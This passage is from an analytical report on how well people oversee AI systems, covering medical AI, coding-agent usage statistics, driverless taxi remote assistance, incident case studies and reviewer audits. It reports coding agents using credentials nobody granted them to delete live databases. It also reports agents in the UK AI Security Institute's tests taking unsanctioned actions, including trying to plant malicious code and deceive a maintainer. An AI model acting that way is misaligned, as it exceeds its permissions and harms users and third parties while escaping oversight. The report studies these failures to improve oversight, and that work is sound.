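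A new hospital or patient population can matter as much as a new version of the model. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An organisation that changes the model, the drug list or the patient population should therefore return to full review until it has new results.

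### Supervisors who lose skill

Supervisors in a trial have usually learned their job without the AI. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they stop using, and the best-known measurement of this with medical AI comes from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial of 685 patients, software that marks adenomas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

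Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had grown used to it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021, and the study compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

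Skill loss is only one of the remaining explanations. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

The fall is harder to interpret because doctors who used the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since the software raised detection in the randomised trials, either something else had changed at the centres or the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out its help. A loss that large within three months seems less likely than a change in patients or workload. Sánchez seems right to class the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Three months is also too short to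 show whether a real loss would grow or last.

Even a smaller loss would matter for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without the software will presumably also notice fewer of the ones it misses. The MASAI result could weaken for the same reason when radiologists who have always worked with AI replace those who trained without it.

A hospital could track its doctors' unaided skill by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations. But if the software works as well as it did in the trials, some of those patients would go home with an adenoma that it would have found. Testing doctors on recorded examinations avoids that harm, but the doctors might look more carefully than usual.

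## Usage records from coding agents and driverless cars

In a trial, researchers decide how people will supervise the AI, whereas users of a commercial product decide for themselves and can change their minds halfway through a job. Companies that sell coding agents keep records of these choices, and driverless taxi companies have given regulators and a US senator some information about how people supervise their cars. The records cover far more cases than any experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to different kinds of supervision, and usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

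### How users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. The most useful data come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions.

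Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. An organisation that reconsiders its oversight only when it installs a new model would miss a change like this.

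The agent also stops by itself. In 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. This is a useful safeguard, but the records don't show when the agent guessed instead of asking. Trinh and colleagues found that agents often guessed when tasks had missing details.

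### Monitoring, or no longer checking

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user changes from a gate to a switch. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together, since someone who approves every action can refuse the next one and has little need to interrupt. Anthropic therefore advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and to ask whether people can intervene when it matters.

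Users may instead have grown tired of the prompts and stopped checking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The records look the same whether a user turns off the prompts to escape them or to concentrate on the overall task.

People who never looked would have little reason to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions is evidence against the crudest version of this explanation. But it is weak evidence of careful monitoring. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Once the prompts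 are off, users correct the agent by interrupting it instead of refusing an action, so interruptions can rise even if users correct the agent less often overall.

The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

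Other users wait and check the finished work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when he needs to. He started one at 10 p.m. that ran unmonitored overnight until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to review. Reviewing finished code can work well when tests show what is wrong with it, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted something. Nuro's engineers therefore block the most dangerous commands. An engineer at another company, Gusto, goes back to approving each action when he works on live infrastructure. These accounts show that some users supervise more closely when the stakes are higher, but not how many do, because Anthropic published them to promote its product.

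All three habits are probably common. In a later Anthropic study, use of Claude Code averaged 20 hours a week, far longer than anyone in the vigilance experiments could watch attentively. The records are good evidence that experienced users supervise differently from beginners, but not that they catch as many errors as beginners do.

Software may also be an unusually favourable case for oversight, since people can test code before they release it. Anthropic's wider developer platform covers other kinds of work, but the company can see only individual actions there, not whole sessions. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in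 a sample of almost a million.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone does not show carelessness. At that rate, users reject 30 commands in every 1,000. If five of the 1,000 are dangerous, the 30 rejected could include all five or none. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence that people approve commands without reading them.

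Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and users know what they want, so they can judge it without having to interpret a command. Many rejections presumably express a preference rather than correct an error, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors, but it does suggest that they read plans. An organisation with little reviewer time would probably gain more from having people review the plan than from having them answer hundreds of prompts, provided that something else checks whether the agent follows the plan.

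Many users see few permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allow certain commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice means almost any action. The 97% excludes commands that these rules allow. A company that requires human approval would need to inspect its employees' settings to know whether anyone is approving commands.

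Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar automated check. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The figures are hard to compare with Claude Code's because they are shares of different things:

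| What happened | How often | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users rejected a command | 3% | Permission prompts |
| Claude Code users rejected a plan | 39% | Plans presented |
| Claude Code users interrupted the agent | 5–9% | Turns |
| Claude Code's automated check blocked something at Gusto | About 10% | Sessions |
| Cursor's automated check blocked an action | About 4% | Actions it reviewed |
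| Cursor's automated check led to an interruption | About 7% | Chats |

Cursor's check reviews only the actions that fixed permissions and isolated environments don't already cover, so its 4% comes from a more doubtful set of actions than Claude Code's 3%. A low interruption rate also mainly measures convenience, since a check that let everything through would never interrupt anyone.

### Harm in flagged sessions

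Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and under its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious, such as deleting rows from a live database, if it was graded at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated ones.

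The result depends on which sessions the software flagged, so it does not show that manual approval is more than twice as dangerous. Suppose each method has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm, and the software flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automated ones, the harmful sessions make up 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, though the two methods are equally dangerous. The software might well flag more automated sessions, since the agent works about nine times longer between interruptions in them and has more time to do something suspicious. If it flags fewer automated sessions than manual ones, the true difference is larger than it looks. Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session the software flagged.

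Users also choose the approval method. If many switch back to manual approval for live systems, as the engineer at Gusto does and Anthropic advises, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage.

The comparison shows that manual approval often failed to prevent serious harm. In each manual session where it failed, either a person approved the harmful action or a standing rule allowed it. The experiment with the testers is stronger evidence of which method catches more harmful actions, because people and the automated check judged the same commands.

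### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. No one on board approves each manoeuvre, and no one watches continuously from a distance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistants respond to requests from the cars, and a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars.

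Waymo's low ratio of remote assistants to cars doesn't prove that the cars deal with the vast majority of situations without asking for help, because the requests are so short. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* cites the ratio as proof and contrasts it with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before relaxing the rule. With about 70 assistants on duty, Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 an hour for each assistant. If a request takes 20 seconds, an assistant who is busy 60% of the time can answer 108 an hour, or about three per ride.

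In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless car companies about their remote assistants. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't calculate the assistants' workload or tell whether a car needs more help in a new city than in an old one.

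The companies were more open about what assistants may do. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's assistants can advise a driverless truck about situations such as an unusual road closure but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. At May Mobility, assistants can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's assistants have tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which it had never used outside training. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets assistants drive, and it allows this only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph.

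A driverless car sends a request for help when its software detects an ambiguous situation. In Motional's example, a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends an assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan to approve or change. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 only about 6% did, because the cars had become better at avoiding them, so assistants who learned the job in 2022 now handle mostly different kinds of requests.

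If nobody answers, the vehicles should stop or pull over safely, so a busy assistant causes a delay rather than an unapproved manoeuvre. Zoox also monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available taxis when necessary. Few of the oversight schemes described so far slow the system down when its human overseers are too busy.

A system that requests human help may get a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and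 nobody was hurt.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when the advice conflicts with what its sensors clearly show, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But the car asked about the bus because it was unsure, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Its first response was right, and the assistant made it worse. This safeguard against bad advice is weakest when the car most needs help. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

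### Crash records and a freeway ban

Crash records can measure the safety of that combination, because they record harm directly and the companies know how far their cars have driven. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that, over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Assistants probably contribute little to avoiding collisions, since even a quick answer takes seconds. When a Waymo car hit a pupil, the assistant became involved after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

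Government figures show that injuries are rare, but they are less useful for comparison. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that companies notified the federal government of 927 crashes in 12 months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals combine companies with very different mileages, so they don't give a crash rate for any one company.

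An AI system's excellent average performance can hide a dangerous weakness. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt at the closure and that no car hit anything. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures, but cars kept entering construction zones after the service resumed.

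Waymo's crash figures don't show that the regulator is wrong. The company began offering passengers freeway rides in California only in November 2025, so the 270 million miles probably come mostly from city streets. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill a road worker, even if the first few cars to do so hit nobody. Remote assistance is also little help if the car mistakes the closed lane for an open one, because nothing will prompt the car to request it.

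Waymo's taxis still run on streets the ban doesn't cover. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Under rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can now also limit fleet size, location, speed or operation in certain weather. These options let a regulator act on near misses without deciding whether the whole service is unsafe.

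### Errors that nobody noticed

Usage records contain only what a person or a system detected. The log of the school bus request would show a question, an answer and a completed journey. The incident became known because the bus had cameras that film passing cars and the school district reported it. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew about driverless cars stuck in traffic lanes only from social media and news reports. The new rules require companies to report each time someone has to retrieve or drive a stuck car.

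Coding agents rarely have an independent check of this kind, so a fall in the override rate (the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change) could mean either that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that reviewers are noticing fewer of them.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's engineers intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures may well reflect a better agent that needs less supervision. But Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, so a mistake that both the engineer and Claude overlooked would count as a success.

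## Incident reports from supervised systems

Some errors that don't appear in usage records are discovered only after they cause serious damage. Investigators can then reconstruct what the system did and what its supervisor knew, sometimes second by second. A supervisor needs attention, information, time, authority and expertise. In each of these four cases, someone was nominally in charge but lacked at least one of them.

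### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

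The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, which Uber had designed it to do because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The operator got no warning during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

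The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had come to rely more heavily on her attention. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, without fully replacing them. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely used the footage to check on them.

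Uber's software was still in development, so failures were to be expected. Human oversight of this limited system was never adequate because it relied on one person staying alert on a repetitive route, which people do badly in vigilance experiments. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's safety systems available again. These changes were more useful than a reminder to pay attention would have been.

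### A deleted database

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident under the username lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a test environment when it found that account credentials did not match. Gizmochina reports that the agent did not ask what to do. It searched the company's code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data.

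Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway, the hosting company, let a single request delete a volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the token the agent used had permissions broad enough that a test could reach live data. Crane was a customer of both companies he criticised, so he is not neutral, and the press coverage relies heavily on his account. But his diagnosis is plausible, because a hurried engineer with the same token could have done the same damage.

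He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent's statement is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be false.

Crane was in charge of the agent, but nothing made it wait for his approval before the deletion, so he had neither the time nor, at that point, the authority to refuse. A weaker agent would probably have stopped at the credentials problem, leaving the separation between test and live data intact. In that sense the system outgrew the oversight scheme, though the scheme was already fragile.

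Other users have had similar losses. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent was evidently still able to make them. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes how Claude Code deleted a website's live infrastructure and backups during a server migration. The entry mentions a lack of manual review and of checks on the backups. In all three cases, a backup that the agent could not delete would have limited the damage, even without human review.

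### Unsanctioned actions during security tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

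AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Agents in ordinary use work under different conditions. But the faulty prompts cannot fully explain what happened, because some agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

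AISI's staff had the authority and expertise to intervene, and they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. But they lacked timely information. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July, from general security monitoring. AISI had no live monitoring of the runs. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring."

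In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because people had asked these systems to hack and given them the means. This is a fair point about who was responsible, but AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, not to deceive anyone.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a system becoming too capable for its oversight scheme. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The most serious attempt failed because the project required approval from a maintainer, who recognised the problem but was not part of AISI's scheme. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

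### A school in Minab

The Pentagon had not released its investigation of the Minab strike by 26 November 2026, so the evidence is much less complete than for Tempe.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from a neighbouring military base by about 2017, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had a website and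 appeared on Google Maps.

Most of the information about how oversight failed comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg, as Torpey reports, that US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Target-list work that had once taken hours now took minutes. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

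Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports a different failure. CNN's sources said databases did contain warnings about severely outdated intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Unlike staff who wrongly trusted Maven to find old records, commanders who saw a warning and went ahead knew the intelligence might be out of date and had the authority to wait, but did not take the time to check. Both accounts could be true of different people. Palantir has reportedly since added software that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This could help staff who don't know a record is out of date, but not if commanders ignore its warnings.

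Responsibility for the strike is still in dispute. US officials have confirmed anonymously that American missiles hit the school, and a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US committed war crimes (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

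AI's role is also disputed. According to Torpey, Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and sees no evidence against its software. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

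Oversight could have failed even if all these statements are true. The Decoder notes that commanders decide on strikes under US doctrine. Their decision protects civilians only if someone has checked the intelligence. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and data on a target are "just the start".

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though many people presumably worked in parallel and prepared some targets in advance, so they had longer than that for each one. But Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left less time for confirmation. If they are right, the main problem was a lack of time. The outdated record was older than the campaign, and staff cuts had already weakened oversight before Maven helped the military choose targets faster than the remaining staff could verify them.

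### Missing conditions compared

| Case | Nominal supervisor | What was missing | Did the system outgrow the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | The operator in the driver's seat | Attention | No, the scheme was never adequate |
| PocketOS, 2026 | The founder using the agent | Time and authority | Partly; the agent found a route that was already open |
| AISI tests, 2026 | The staff running the tests | Information | Yes; AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models |
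| Minab, 2026 | Military commanders | Time, and possibly information, according to unnamed officials | In volume, if the reports are right; the scheme was already weak |

The last column affects the remedy. Uber could not have made its scheme adequate by going back to an earlier version of the software, because the scheme itself was the problem, but AISI could have kept its old arrangement for older models and required tighter network controls for new ones.

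Lack of expertise was not the main gap in any of these cases, although the cuts to the civilian-harm teams must have removed some expertise. This doesn't show that expertise rarely matters, because failures caused by a lack of it can be harder to notice. A deleted database gets noticed the same day, but when a reviewer knows too little to recognise a wrong diagnosis, the patient may get worse without anyone connecting it to the AI.

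### How failures happen, and how often

Incident reports are good at showing how a failure happens. Uber's crash rate would not have shown the one-second delay before braking, or that the software repeatedly discarded the earlier positions of the woman the car hit. An engineer who knows the sequence of events can see several places to intervene.

Incident reports are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Three deleted databases in less than a year could come from a few thousand comparable sessions or from many millions. Some failures may also go unreported, since a company that restores its data from a backup may never tell anyone.

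AISI's report is unusual in giving the number of runs. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of runs overall, and the figures imply nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because AISI had disabled safeguards and used only one kind of task. Some runs also influenced later ones, because agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

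In hindsight, a warning that someone ignored before a disaster looks decisive, but its value depends on how many other cases carried the same warning. If 600 of 1,000 target files had an alert about old intelligence, the alert would barely have distinguished the school from the other sites, and the lesson would be that the military had far too many unverified targets. If only five files had one, someone could have checked all five in time, and skipping the check would be much harder to excuse. The public accounts do not give the number of files with the alert.

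The quality of a report also depends on who investigates. The NTSB is independent and does not assign blame, so it can examine the company as closely as the operator. AISI investigated itself, though it published its findings and plans an outside review by METR. According to Cohen's sources, the military had not ordered a standard in-depth intelligence review after Minab as of early July. One US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

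### Near misses as triggers

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone happened to stop it. In September 2026, Torpey reported that a chatbot had falsely told a US special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. Walker (2026) explains in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* that a human wrote the analysis but relied on the AI's false claims. A commander reading the analysis would have had no obvious reason to treat it as AI output.

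Near misses can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, at much lower cost and usually sooner. If one in 20 failures of some kind ends in serious harm, an organisation that waits for the harm will on average pass up 19 earlier chances to fix the problem. They therefore belong among an oversight scheme's triggers, the conditions fixed in advance that force an escalation or a change. These four cases suggest some examples:

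- a supervisor repeatedly looks away from a system that needs constant watching
- an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task
- someone outside the scheme is the one who stops a harmful action
- staff approve a high-stakes action without resolving a warning about it.

One serious near miss should be enough to pause the system, remove a permission or return to full review until someone has found the cause. Uber's operator looked away for long periods throughout her last trip. If she or her colleagues had done the same on earlier trips, the company's cameras would have recorded it.

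A trigger based on the total number of near misses would work less well, because the total rises when staff report them more honestly and falls when staff expect punishment or reviewers stop noticing. The organisation should respond to the kind of failure and how bad it could have been, much as California did after Waymo's near misses on freeways.

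## Audits, planted errors and automated monitors

An organisation can find weaknesses in its oversight scheme earlier by measuring its reviewers than by waiting for near misses, which show a weakness only after an error has got past a reviewer. The easiest measurements come from records the organisation already keeps.

### Override rate and response time

IMDA suggests two indicators for auditing human oversight. One is the override rate, since reviewers who almost never reject or change anything may be rubber-stamping. The other is response time, since very quick decisions may come from automation bias or fatigue.

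Both are cheap to track, but neither is enough. In the online shop, clerks reject 650 of 10,000 refunds a month, an override rate of 6.5%. Suppose the rate drops to about 3.3%. The clerks may have stopped reading half of the refunds, or the agent may be making fewer errors and attaching clearer evidence:

| | Careless clerks | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 200 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 80% |
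| False alarm rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Refunds rejected | 325 | 328 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 120 | 20 |
| Monthly loss from wrong refunds | €6,000 | €1,000 |

The override rate is nearly the same in both cases, but the loss is six times as large in one. Average response time might not help either. It could fall from four minutes to two because clerks approve half the refunds unread, or because clearer photos make every refund quicker to judge.

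The spread of response times is more useful than the average. A clerk who approves hundreds of refunds, each in less time than it takes to open the photo, isn't looking at the photos.

IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This works best when the shop assigns refunds to clerks at random, because otherwise the clerk who gets the hardest cases will stand out. It fails if the whole team becomes careless. Setting a minimum override rate would be worse than doing nothing, since a clerk could meet it by rejecting sound refunds.

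### Planted errors at airports

Planted errors can help show whether clerks are stopping few refunds because they are careless or because the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the shop hides 100 known errors among the month's refunds, careless clerks will stop about 40 of them and careful clerks about 80.

Airports have used this method for years. Their software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain if they catch too few planted images, and to pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

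A planted image is useful only if catching it resembles catching a real threat. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using four years of records from a European airport that covered 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared the records with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

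However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing teams or noticing a decline than for measuring exactly how many real errors get through.

### Choosing, placing and scoring them

Some planted errors are too easy because they look artificial. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images for the 2022 study, they found about a third unrealistic, such as one showing a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They found 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

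Visible flaws in planted threats seem to raise the catch rate only modestly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find. Without that flaw, the miss rate at the airport would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The researchers recommend inserting threats into moderately full bags, where they look more natural. A shop could similarly change one detail in a genuine refund request instead of inventing a customer and an order.

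Real past mistakes test reviewers better than invented ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI models that review chip designs, found that artificial bugs concealed the models' tendency to miss bugs, and it recommends using real defects where possible.

The mix of planted errors matters more than their appearance. The shop's clerks catch 95% of obvious errors and 35% of subtle ones. If every planted error is obvious, the shop will measure a catch rate of 95% when the true rate is 80%. It will still measure 95% after the model upgrade, which removes most of the agent's obvious errors and lowers the true catch rate to 65%. The shop should score each kind separately and weight the results by how common each kind is among the agent's real errors.

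The shop should place planted errors in the ordinary queue at random times, including at the end of long shifts, with nothing to mark them as tests. If a clerk approves one, the software has to cancel it before money leaves the account. The planting also has to continue all year. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a steady supply of planted errors makes reviewers somewhat more alert, which is one reason airports use them. If the shop plants errors for only one week a year, it will measure a level of alertness that reviewers lose the week after.

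Instant feedback also has a drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software reports no planted image in it. Airports therefore still need covert tests with real objects.

A clerk who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the shop should also plant refunds it knows are sound and count how many the clerks reject. The airport records had no usable figure for false alarms. It also helps to ask for a reason and count a catch only if the reason is right. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI code reviewers' explanations identified the planted defect in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections, according to the judge that checked them.

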